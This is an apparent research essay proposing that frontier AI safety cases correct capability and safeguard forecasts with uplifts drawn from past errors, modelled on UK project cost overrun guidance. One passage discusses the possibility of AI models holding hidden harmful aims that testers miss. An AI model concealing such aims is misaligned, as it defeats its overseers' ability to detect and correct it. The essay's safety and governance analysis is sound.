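# Empirically calibrated uplifts for capability forecasts in frontier AI safety cases

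## Safety cases, forecasts and uplifts

An uplift is an adjustment that a forecaster adds to a prediction to correct for past errors in similar predictions. British officials have applied uplifts to the estimated costs of public projects since the early 2000s. If road schemes typically cost 15% more than planned, for example, an official adds 15% to the estimate for the next road. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, also have to predict how capable a model will become and how well their safeguards (measures meant to keep its capabilities from causing harm) will work. They rely on both predictions when they argue that a model is safe to train or release. Uplifts might make those arguments more reliable, provided that enough past errors are on record and that future errors resemble them.

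### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Its single top-level claim is that the system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer breaks this claim into narrower ones that together imply it, and supports each with evidence, such as test results or the findings of outsiders who tried to misuse the system. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, put the burden of proof on the developer, so a reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the argument succeeds.

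They also sketched what a case for a model of that time might look like. In the sketch, the risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more. The sketch then uses an "inability argument" that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried, because it lacks certain dangerous capabilities. Experts decide which capabilities would matter, evaluators test for them, and the results serve as evidence.

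Safety cases come from industries in which a failure can kill many people. The UK formally introduced them for nuclear power in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Energy, petrochemical and transport companies adopted them after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that fixed design rules gave companies little reason to examine their own hazards. The aerospace, defence and self-driving car industries followed. There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective, and that some critics say they create a false sense of assurance.

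Safety cases came to AI recently. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, made them a research agenda in 2024. Google DeepMind (2025) then announced that a model with critical capabilities would go on general release only after a governance body had approved its safety case. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current version of that policy, this requirement applies once a model reaches a "critical capability level", Google's name for a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, starts earlier. It calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues, and treats full safety cases as an aspiration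 for now. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, a colleague must write a counter-report with an independent estimate of the risk, and each senior reviewer holds a veto. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which weigh its models' capabilities and safeguards together to judge the risk of catastrophe.

All of these documents make claims that go further than their test results. A test records what a model did on one occasion, with the prompts and tools the testers gave it. The top claim covers months of use by people who may have better prompts and tools. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists features that distinguish AI safety cases from engineering ones, and most of them widen this gap: developers discover a model's capabilities instead of specifying them, they lack a ground truth to check results against,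 and the system keeps changing after the assessment.

Buhl and colleagues included the prediction in their sketch as an assumption. The developer allows a buffer for one year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). The buffer also covers further training with more than a tenth of the original run's computing power. Once actual progress uses up the buffer, the developer must prepare a new case. Google similarly sets "alert thresholds" to flag a model that may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and it may move them if the pace of progress suggests that its "safety buffer" has become too small.

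Claims about safeguards also involve predictions. Google's assessors can consider how likely someone is to get around the safeguards and how much the model might improve after the assessment. When they can't answer a question by testing, they use experts' estimates.

Feakins and colleagues think that AI safety cases rely too heavily on tests done at release. Aerospace engineers consider an engine safe because of the decisions they made throughout its development, and a bird-strike test is one step among many. A developer that can't cite such decisions has to rely more on its tests, and therefore on its extrapolations from them.

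### The inside view and the outside view

A forecaster who takes the inside view reasons from a plan's goals, resources, foreseeable obstacles and other details, while one who takes the outside view sets those details aside and looks at how similar plans turned out. The distinction goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Flyvbjerg (2006) retells Kahneman's example of it in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*.

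Kahneman was on a team of academics and teachers writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert to recall comparable teams at the same stage. He answered that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and he rated the present team slightly below average. He had known about those teams all along but had not used that knowledge until he was asked. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

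That is one anecdote, but experiments have found a similar effect. New students at one college expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers. A second group, asked first about their own and their peers' entrance scores, gave ratings that were 20% lower. These students were still overconfident, so the outside view reduced the error but didn't remove it.

Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, argues that errors in project forecasts are mostly systematic. If poor data and models were the only cause, the errors would scatter around zero and shrink as the data and models improved. In his international sample, costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail projects, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads, and forecasts got no more accurate over 70 years.

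Flyvbjerg explains the gap in two ways. Optimism bias is the systematic tendency of sincere forecasters to make estimates that are more favourable than the actual results. Strategic misrepresentation is the deliberate distortion of an estimate to win approval, as when a promoter understates costs so that a project gets funded ahead of its rivals. He expects optimism bias to explain more of the gap where political and organisational pressure is low, and misrepresentation to explain more where it is high. A company whose safety case decides whether it can sell a valuable model is under a good deal of pressure, which gives a reviewer reason to be cautious but is not evidence that any developer has distorted a forecast.

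### From a reference class to an uplift

Reference class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one for their errors to be informative. The forecaster chooses a class, works out the distribution of its outcomes, and places the new case within that distribution. The class must be broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, and these requirements are in tension. Flyvbjerg (2004) puts the usual minimum at ten projects in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, his guidance for the UK Department for Transport.

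The same guidance contains a simple sum. Planners estimate that a new motorway will cost £100 million. For each completed road project in the reference class, the overrun is the actual cost minus the estimated cost, as a percentage of the estimate. The planners read an uplift off the distribution of these overruns and apply it:

adjusted estimate = original estimate × (1 + uplift)

Half of the past projects overran by 15% or less (the P50 value), so a budget of £115 million has an even chance of being overspent. Four in five overran by 32% or less (the P80 value), so a budget of £132 million has a one-in-five chance.

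Both budgets are based on the same record, and the extra £17 million makes an overrun less likely. Flyvbjerg recommends P50 only to funders who can tolerate a high risk of overrun, or who pay for many projects and can cover an overrun on one with savings on another. For a stand-alone project with no other funds to draw on, he recommends P80 or higher.

An uplift is attractive because it can be applied without knowing why past estimates were wrong. The measured gap between estimates and outcomes includes the effects of both honest optimism and deliberate distortion. Optimism can still return when someone places a project within the distribution, because that step involves intuition. Flyvbjerg acknowledges this in his guidance, although he also writes that the outside view bypasses human bias.

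HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising spending, still requires officials to raise their estimates of cost and duration and to lower their estimates of benefits. Officials should use their organisation's past forecast errors to help set the size of these adjustments, but can use generic values if they have no such records. An example in HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* applies a generic uplift of 66% to a £100 million engineering project, which raises the estimated cost to £166 million.

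### The same correction for AI

The proposal is to treat predictions in AI safety cases in this way. Capability forecasts predict what a model will be able to do at a later date, at a larger scale or with better tools and prompting. A developer or regulator would collect past forecasts, compare them with what the models could actually do, and add an uplift to the next forecast. It would do the same for predictions of how well safeguards work.

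As an invented example, suppose that a developer expects its model to complete 40% of a set of hacking tasks in a year's time, that the capability threshold is 50%, and that earlier forecasts of this sort missed by the same margins as the British road estimates. The corrected forecast is then 46% at P50 and about 53% at P80. The model stays below the threshold at P50 but crosses it at P80, so the choice of percentile decides whether the argument holds. Flyvbjerg's advice on stand-alone projects seems the better guide here, because one model turning out weaker than expected doesn't offset another turning out too dangerous.

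For safeguards, the cautious correction lowers the forecast. A safeguard's effectiveness resembles a benefit in the Treasury's scheme, so the harmful mistake is to predict too much of it, whereas dangerous capability resembles a cost, which is harmful to underestimate. If a developer expects a filter to block 95% of dangerous requests, and past filters fell ten percentage points short of their makers' forecasts, the corrected forecast is 85%. This triples the number of dangerous requests expected to get through, from 5 in every 100 to 15.

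However, past forecasts may have erred in either direction, regardless of which direction is safe. A company with a product to sell may well predict more capability than it delivers, and a record of such forecasts would call for a downward correction. Whether a reviewer should ever accept such a correction to a forecast of dangerous capability is a matter of policy. This question seldom arises with British cost estimates, because they tend to err in the harmful direction.

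As of December 2026, no paper, regulator or AI developer appears to have proposed basing the size of an uplift on measured errors in past predictions of capability or safeguard effectiveness. The buffers that Buhl and colleagues and Google describe come closest. They also leave room for progress, but their size depends on how much progress the developer expects, so a developer that habitually expects too little will forecast too low and set too small a buffer.

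Other work uses only part of this idea. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases and determining how much confidence they deserve, to an argument about cyberattacks. This produces a level of confidence in the argument, not a correction to a number inside it. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) applies reference classes to the risk of catastrophe from superhuman AI systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) looks for unresolved problems at each stage of risk management but deliberately proposes no specific solutions.

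The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects that there is no reference class for estimating the chance that AI destroys humanity. The objection has force there, since there are no past cases to count. It is weaker against capability forecasts, because a prediction of next year's test score can be checked next year, and the errors can be collected into a record. Flyvbjerg's caveats about his own method are harder to answer. He accepts that a good reference class is difficult to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes. A safety case most needs to allow for a jump in capability larger than any on record, and an uplift calculated from that record could be too small to cover it.

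## Which predictions in a safety case an uplift could adjust

An uplift corrects a number, but most claims in a safety case are made in words, such as "this model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack". To apply an uplift, one must first find the forecasts behind those claims and express them as figures. The forecasts must also have outturns, which are the actual results to compare with the predictions, because the correction is calculated from past errors.

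### The predictions in an inability argument

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument about cyberattacks. Its top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two narrower claims support this, that the system would not give attackers extra help with conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Steve Barrett and colleagues, develops the claim about novel attacks with invented figures. In that version, the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. No past novel attack has cost more than $1 billion in the seven days after its detection, and the argument is that an AI-enabled one would not either.

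The claim about conventional attacks concerns the most the model could do, but it depends on tests that may draw out less. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what better prompting, tools or further training would draw out. If a model solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks in the developer's test and 42% when a more skilled team tries, the gap is at least 12 percentage points, since a third team might do better still. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared three company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three call for tests designed to draw out a model's full capabilities, but a developer that follows such a policy still has to assume that its tests succeeded.

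Later tools and further training could raise the score again, so the forecast here is how much the same model will gain on the same tasks during the period the safety case covers. Ziosi and colleagues consider methods for anticipating misuse to be immature, particularly for models whose capabilities depend on prompting, tools and the other systems they interact with. A team that retests the model a year later will measure this gain together with the original shortfall in testing, unless it also reruns the old tools. Combining the two may not matter much for an uplift, since the safety case has to allow for both.

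Who can retest a model depends on how the developer releases it. Buhl and colleagues count both publishing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and offering access through an online interface as deployment. Anyone with the equipment can retest or retrain a model whose weights are public. Otherwise, outsiders need the developer's permission, and the old model has to remain available.

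The argument also assumes that no model it covers will cross a capability threshold before the next assessment. This is a forecast of a date. If no model has crossed the threshold when someone checks, they learn only that the true date is later, which is still useful.

An inability argument doesn't strictly need safeguards, but Barrett and colleagues' version includes one, a seven-day shutdown. They support it with a successful test of the emergency procedure, then question whether staff would follow the procedure under pressure. A developer that can no longer claim inability relies far more on safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Its logs will record what the filters caught but not everything they missed, so the developer also needs people to try to get past them.

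| Prediction | Quantity and unit | When an outturn appears | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test drew out the model's full ability | Best later score minus test score, in percentage points | When someone retests the same model with better methods | Developer; outside evaluators with access |
| New tools and further training will add little | Gain by the same model on the same tasks, in percentage points | At the end of the period the case covers | Developer and evaluators; anyone, if the weights are public |
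| No model will cross a threshold before the next assessment | Date of first crossing, in months from the forecast | At the crossing, or at the next assessment if there is none | Developer first, then evaluators and regulators |
| Filters will hold in use as they did in testing | Share of dangerous requests that get through, in percent | From the first day of release | Developer, from logs; outside testers |
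| The developer will shut the model down in time | Time from the start of an attack to shutdown, in days | At the first real attack; drills give an earlier approximation | Developer; regulators, from incident reports |
| The model will not cause a catastrophe | Probability per year | Probably never | Nobody, unless it happens |

### Predictions that can be scored

To score a prediction, a reviewer needs a quantity, a fixed way of measuring it and a date. Subtracting the prediction from the outcome gives an error, and an uplift is a percentile of many such errors. Predictions of benchmark results, the dates on which models cross thresholds, and time horizons can all meet these conditions. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

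An empirically calibrated uplift can't adjust the predicted probability of a catastrophe, because years without one provide too little evidence of whether the prediction is accurate. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance at one in ten million when it is really one in a hundred. A year without a catastrophe is almost certain on the developer's figure and 99% likely on the true one, so it is little evidence for either figure over the other. Even ten such years in a row would be 90% likely on the true figure. Showing by observation alone, with 95% confidence, that the yearly chance is below one in ten million would take about 30 million years without a catastrophe. A catastrophe would be informative, but waiting for one would be an unacceptable way to collect data.

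Some claims have no outturn because nobody runs the experiment. If a developer releases a model with safeguards, no one finds out whether it would have been harmless without them. Other claims concern things that may stay hidden. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes the claim that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely, meaning that Anthropic's models probably don't have harmful aims that the company doesn't know about. One supporting claim cites experience with earlier Anthropic models, which is a form of the outside view. But if testers missed such aims in the earlier models, their record would still look reassuring.

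A prediction about something observable may still be too vague to score. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the unreleased model Astra "may meet" the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet it. Because "may" is compatible with either result, there is no error to calculate. A stated probability, such as 70%, would have been usable alongside other forecasts of the same kind.

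The threshold also leaves room for judgement. A model meets it if, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI made the prediction and also decided whether it had come true. An outside evaluator would be a better judge, especially if errors in this forecast will determine how strictly a reviewer treats the company's next one.

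Pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, is at the other extreme. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use it to forecast a model's strength at that point. A developer can predict loss before a training run and measure it afterwards, so errors would be easy to collect. However, pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A company could predict loss almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about its model's hacking ability, and an uplift calculated from the loss errors would then be far too small.

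Benchmarks have a milder form of the same problem. An uplift can correct the forecast that a model will solve 40% of a set of hacking tasks, but not the experts' view of how much real damage a model with that score could do.

### What the EU Code requires

The most relevant rules are in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. The Commission describes the Code as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have signed it, according to a speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the research group FAR.AI's website.

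Signatories divide each major risk into tiers defined by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's current level. For each risk with tiers, each signatory estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other companies. It must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. METR (2025) included a section for these estimates in a template that companies can adapt for their own frameworks.

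These timelines are capability forecasts, and a reviewer could score most of them. The exceptions would be ranges so wide that almost any date falls inside them, such as a company's forecast that it will reach a tier "between 2027 and 2035".

The Code also requires a safety margin when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for capability improvements after the assessment, ways people might defeat the safeguards, and weaknesses in the assessment itself. The Code's examples of such weaknesses are under-elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". No other current rule appears to come as close to an uplift, which measures the historical accuracy of assessments. But the Code mentions historical accuracy only as an example in brackets. It sets no minimum margin, gives no method for calculating one and doesn't require anyone to keep a record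 of past accuracy, so a company could probably comply by writing a paragraph of reasoning.

Several other provisions would help someone who wanted to build the record anyway:

- Companies must make their best efforts to monitor released models for information that bears on their timelines.
- Before release, a company files a Model Report, which describes its safety margins, the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail, and how its next models may differ in capability.
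- It updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.
- After a serious incident, it reports the dates, the chain of events and any safeguards that failed.

All of this goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Office also receives each company's unredacted framework and a log of changes with each revision. It could therefore compare old timelines with later reports and pool the errors across companies, which no single developer can do. The Code does not require this. The experts who led the drafting also doubted that the Office had the capacity to follow the technology closely. They wrote that nobody there was responsible for scanning the frontier of AI development, and they recommended a dedicated foresight unit.

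### What company frameworks say about forecasts

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current in December 2026, includes a forecast in its threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also treats the threshold as met if it observes or expects two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in a single year, and AI's own contribution to research is a plausible cause. If computing power and better algorithms together normally amount to a ninefold scale-up in a year, the doubled rate would be 81-fold.

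Because an expectation is enough, Anthropic can apply stronger safeguards before the acceleration arrives, which is sensible for safety. Someone could later check whether the expectation was right, but the policy doesn't provide for this. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, in which it must review changes to its safeguards, decisions to use new models internally and any safety goals it missed. It doesn't have to compare its earlier capability predictions with what the models turned out to do. Anthropic also says in the policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so there may be no fixed measure for scoring a forecast made today.

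Anthropic keeps a record of this kind for its own safety work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives goals with their target dates, a statement of confidence and the result. In February 2026, for example, the company set out to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of its bug bounty participants. It set a target date of 1 January 2027, expressed "moderate confidence", and finished on 6 October 2026. The work took 229 days instead of the planned 316, an overrun of minus 28% by Flyvbjerg's formula. An uplift can't be based on a single goal graded by the company that set it, and a target is partly an aspiration. However, the entry contains most of what is needed to score a capability forecast.

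In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit the EU Code and California's frontier AI law, and kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after Astra had approached the Critical cyber threshold.

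When a model reaches one of Google's alert thresholds, governance bodies review and approve a response plan, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the framework. The plan covers what the company should do next. Neither Google nor OpenAI appears to require its staff to check whether the company had expected to reach the threshold at that time. So as of December 2026, none of these three companies seems to require that past capability predictions be scored.

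Much of the language in company frameworks would make predictions difficult to score in any case. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%, for a policy it has since rewritten. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and the thresholds often used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies pair a measurable indicator of risk with a measurable indicator of how well the safeguards work, so that when the first reaches a set level, the second must reach a set level too. Forecasts of either indicator would be well suited to an uplift.

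### Confidence in a claim, and where an uplift enters

Barrett and colleagues separate the probability stated in a claim from the confidence that the argument for it deserves. They compare a safety case to a weather forecast. If a forecaster's predictions of sunshine have been wrong one time in 20, and the past is a fair guide to the future, a listener can be 95% confident in the next one. The 95% describes the forecaster's method and is based on a track record, as an uplift would be.

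Barrett and colleagues apply a method called Assurance 2.0. Under it, a developer first shows that the argument is logically sound, then looks for "defeaters", which are doubts that contradict a claim, undermine its evidence or break the link between the two, and finally judges whether the remaining doubts are tolerable. To put numbers on the claims that rest directly on evidence, Barrett and colleagues used a version of the Delphi method, which collects estimates from a panel of experts, but with language models as the experts. They value this approach because it is reproducible and more transparent than human judgement. However, a panel of models could make the same mistake every time, and only comparing its estimates with actual outcomes would reveal it.

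They then combined the numbers for a fragment of the cyber argument with seven components. If all seven must hold and are independent of one another, the overall confidence is their product:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95, whereas 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

To be 95% confident in this small fragment, a developer therefore has to be about 99.3% confident in each of its seven parts. Separate arguments for the same claim would ease the requirement, but a full safety case has many more parts.

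Safety engineers are mostly sceptical of such numbers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively. An earlier review by Graydon and Holloway found that proponents usually illustrate their methods with examples and seldom test them against history. Even Bloomfield and Rushby, whose account of Assurance 2.0 the paper follows, put little weight on the absolute values and recommend using them only to compare arguments. An uplift avoids part of this criticism because it starts from measured errors, but it can help only with claims that have a track record.

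An uplift would adjust the predicted figure in a claim before anyone assigns confidence to the claim. In the invented hacking forecast from the previous section, the P80 uplift raises the expected score from 40% to about 53%, and the reviewer compares the higher figure with the threshold. If the new forecast resembles the past forecasts behind the uplift, there is roughly an 80% chance that the model will score 53% or less. A reviewer who then lowered that confidence because past forecasts had been poor would be counting the same errors twice.

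An uplift could also replace some of the assumptions that link evidence to a claim. In their argument for the seven-day shutdown, Barrett and colleagues assume that the test of the emergency procedure is "representative of real-world conditions". If real shutdowns had typically taken 40% longer than drills, a six-day drill would imply a real shutdown of 8.4 days, and the seven-day claim would fail.

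The length of a forecasting record limits the confidence it can support. To read a 99.3% value directly from past errors, one would need about 143 forecasts before expecting even one error to exceed it, whereas Flyvbjerg's usual minimum for a reference class is ten. An uplift based on a few dozen forecasts with known outcomes could correct the typical error in a capability forecast, but it would fall well short of the near-certainty that Barrett and colleagues' calculation requires for each part.

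## How the UK government derived uplifts from past projects

The British uplifts come from two studies. In a 2002 study for HM Treasury, the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald compared the planned and actual costs of large public projects and gave an average overrun for each type of project. In a 2004 study for the Department for Transport, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI made the same comparison for transport schemes but gave the whole distribution of overruns, which officials need to set a budget with a chosen chance of holding.

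### Which projects and which estimates

HM Treasury commissioned the first study while it was revising the Green Book. Until then, officials had discounted future costs and benefits by 6% a year, a rate that included an allowance for the risks of public procurement. According to Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002), this allowance was too blunt, because risks vary between projects, and it favoured projects whose costs came late. An explicit adjustment based on how similar projects had turned out was to replace it.

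The Treasury supplied a list of 60 projects, and Mott MacDonald added 20 more. All were worth over £40 million in 2001 prices and dated from the previous 20 years. The selectors took every eligible project from each department's major capital programme, or the ten largest if there were more than ten. Mott MacDonald then dropped 30 projects for lack of information, which left 50. The government had procured 39 of these conventionally and 11 through private finance deals, in which a company pays for an asset and the government pays to use it.

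The sample therefore leans towards large projects and those with usable records. Records were often disorganised, and project teams had generally not reviewed their projects after completion.

For each project, the researchers calculated the overrun as a percentage of the estimate, the same measure Flyvbjerg uses. They converted the estimated and actual costs to the prices of a common year so that inflation didn't count as an overrun. If a document gave no price year, they assumed its figures were in the prices of the year of the estimate or payment. They also removed contingencies (money set aside for surprises) from the estimates, but could not always identify them.

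The estimates came from business cases. A British project has three, each more detailed than the last: the strategic outline case, the outline business case and the full business case. The researchers used an estimate from one of the first two for conventional projects, but they generally had only the full business case for privately financed ones.

The study's cost overruns for conventional and privately financed projects are hard to compare. Conventional projects overran their capital costs by 47% on average and privately financed ones by 1%. But the privately financed projects were measured against a later estimate, made after planners had already dealt with many of the problems, and the 1% counts only extra payments by the government.

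### The Treasury's ranges

Mott MacDonald first sorted the projects by sector. It found that typical prisons and hospitals overran by similar amounts, so it regrouped the projects by type of work. HM Treasury published the resulting percentages as guidance in 2003. Its *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* classifies a building or civil engineering project as "non-standard" if it is innovative, mostly unique, or unusually complex or difficult to build.

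For each project type, the table shows the published range, the average that Mott MacDonald recorded, and the number of conventional projects on its list. Some averages may be based on fewer projects, because the researchers left a project out of any calculation for which it lacked data.

| Project type | Conventional projects listed | Recorded average cost overrun | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
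| Standard buildings | 14 | 24% | 24% | 2% |
| Non-standard buildings | 7 | 51% | 51% | 4% |
| Standard civil engineering | 3 | 44% | 44% | 3% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 13 | 66% | 66% | 6% |
| Equipment and development | 1 | 214% | 200% | 10% |
| Outsourcing (operating costs) | 1 | 41% | 41% | 0% |

An official starts from the upper bound for the project's type. If a building is 30% non-standard and 70% standard by cost, and the two parts can't be separated, the official starts from the weighted average of the two upper bounds, which is 0.3 × 51% + 0.7 × 24%, or about 32%.

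The name "upper bound" is misleading because the figure is the historical average overrun for conventional projects, measured at around the outline business case, rather than a worst case. Mott MacDonald used the historical average as the upper figure because the worst of the recently completed projects overran by about that much. Light rail schemes in its sample overran by an average of 159%, yet every rail project on its list belongs to non-standard civil engineering, which has an upper bound of 66%. HM Treasury also warns that an estimate made before the outline business case may need a larger uplift.

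The lower bound is the overrun to aim for by the time the government awards the contract, if it manages the risks well. Mott MacDonald set it by allowing for recent improvements in practice, so it doesn't correspond to any percentile of the recorded overruns.

Some of the averages rest on very little evidence. The only conventional equipment project on the list is a ship lift at the Faslane naval base, and the 200% figure derived from it became the government's starting value for software projects as well. Mott MacDonald considered the figure consistent with its experience elsewhere. It also observed that clients tended to abandon such projects once the overrun reached 150%, so a sample of completed projects would miss some of the worst cases. One road with a major environmental problem strongly influenced the average for standard civil engineering.

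The same review's uplifts for construction time show how much judgement went into the final figures. Standard civil engineering projects had taken 34% longer than planned and non-standard ones 15% longer, but the published upper bounds are 20% and 25% respectively. Mott MacDonald explains in general terms that it allowed for better procurement and left out the most extreme projects, which would explain the decrease for standard projects but not the increase for non-standard ones. A reader can repeat the measurement of overruns from the review, but not every step from there to the guidance.

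Other British studies of the period found smaller overruns. Mott MacDonald found that capital costs overran by 38% on average across all its projects. The average overrun was 12% in departments' returns to the Treasury for 1994–95, which covered 807 mostly smaller projects, and 19% in a study of 283 projects from published spending plans. A few innovative projects had pulled up Mott MacDonald's average, and its median was also 19%. The consultants could not fully reconcile the results. They based the uplifts on their own higher figures to be prudent, since officials could lower a high starting value by demonstrating good management. If the consultants had used the 1994–95 returns instead, the uplifts would have been about a third as large on average.

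### How causes of overrun got their percentages

Mott MacDonald also collected evidence on why each project had overrun. Its form listed 21 possible causes, from poor contractors to changes in legislation, with space to add others. The researchers divided each overrun among the causes by percentage, relying heavily on interviewees' accounts. They then averaged the percentages across the projects of each type that had overrun.

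For non-standard buildings, an inadequate business case, meaning one with poorly defined requirements or scope, accounted for 35% of the cost overrun, the largest share of any cause. Disputes and claims came second with 16%. The published guidance lists these shares as 23% and 11%. Mott MacDonald had adjusted its results for changes in practice but gives no formula for the new shares.

The adjustment was much larger for equipment projects. The recorded overrun had four causes: an inadequate business case (58%), environmental impact (19%), late involvement of the contractor (12%) and a complex contract (11%). In the guidance, new technology accounts for 18% and the degree of innovation for 17%, although neither is among the four recorded causes. Mott MacDonald says it knew of some causes, including technology, from projects outside the study.

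These percentages limit how far an official can lower the uplift by applying reduction factors. An inadequate business case accounts for 23% of the 51% uplift on a non-standard building, so an official who shows that the business case is sound can remove at most about 12 percentage points. The total overrun is measured, but its division among causes is largely the opinion of people looking back on their own projects. Evaluators who divided the error in a capability forecast between, say, weak prompting and unexpected gains from further training would also be relying largely on opinion, unless they could rerun the test with one factor changed at a time.

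### The transport uplifts

HM Treasury intended its percentages for departments without better data of their own. The Department for Transport responded by commissioning uplifts for transport schemes, and Flyvbjerg later described this work as the first practical use of reference class forecasting.

He began by sorting transport schemes into classes, merging types whose overruns were statistically similar so that each class was large enough. Tests on an international database supported grouping motorways with trunk roads, metros with conventional and high-speed rail, and bridges with tunnels. He had too little data on other schemes, so he grouped them by resemblance. For example, he put cycle paths with roads, and guided buses with roads if they ran on ordinary wheels or with rail if they ran on tracks.

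He then defined the estimate as the budget when the government approved the project, and the outturn as the cost in the accounts at completion, both in constant prices. If no estimate survived from the date of approval, he used the closest one available. This was usually a later one, which tends to make the overrun look smaller.

Construction cost data were available for 353 projects. Flyvbjerg rejected 85 because the data were poor and kept only projects in Europe and North America, which left 252. For each class of project, he plotted the share of projects with overruns at or below each value. Officials read the uplift for a given risk of overrun from this curve.

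A small invented example shows the procedure. Suppose that ten past projects, each with an estimate of £100 million, had these overruns, in percent:

−5, 0, 4, 9, 12, 18, 25, 31, 48, 90

Five of the ten projects overran by 12% or less, so the P50 uplift is 12%. Eight overran by 31% or less, so the P80 uplift is 31%. Statistical software may interpolate between neighbouring values instead, which can change an uplift by several percentage points when there are only ten projects.

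The real classes gave the following uplifts:

| Class | Projects | Of which British | P50 | P80 | P90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 128 | 15% | 32% | 45% |
| Rail | 46 | 3 | 40% | 57% | 68% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 4 | 23% | 55% | 83% |

The ranking of the classes by overrun depends on the percentile. A typical rail project overruns by more than a typical bridge or tunnel, but the worst bridges and tunnels overrun by more than the worst rail projects. Averages alone would not show this. The estimates at high percentiles are also the least certain, since only three or four of the 34 bridges and tunnels lie above the P90 value.

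Foreign projects dominate two of the three classes. Flyvbjerg compared British and foreign overruns and found no significant difference in any class, but a test with three or four British projects could miss even a large difference. He acknowledged this and recommended repeating the tests with more British data. In the meantime, he argued for pooling British and foreign projects because the same international contractors build them, under similar institutions and with similar risks. Oxford Global Projects' *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* later added more projects and estimates from earlier business cases.

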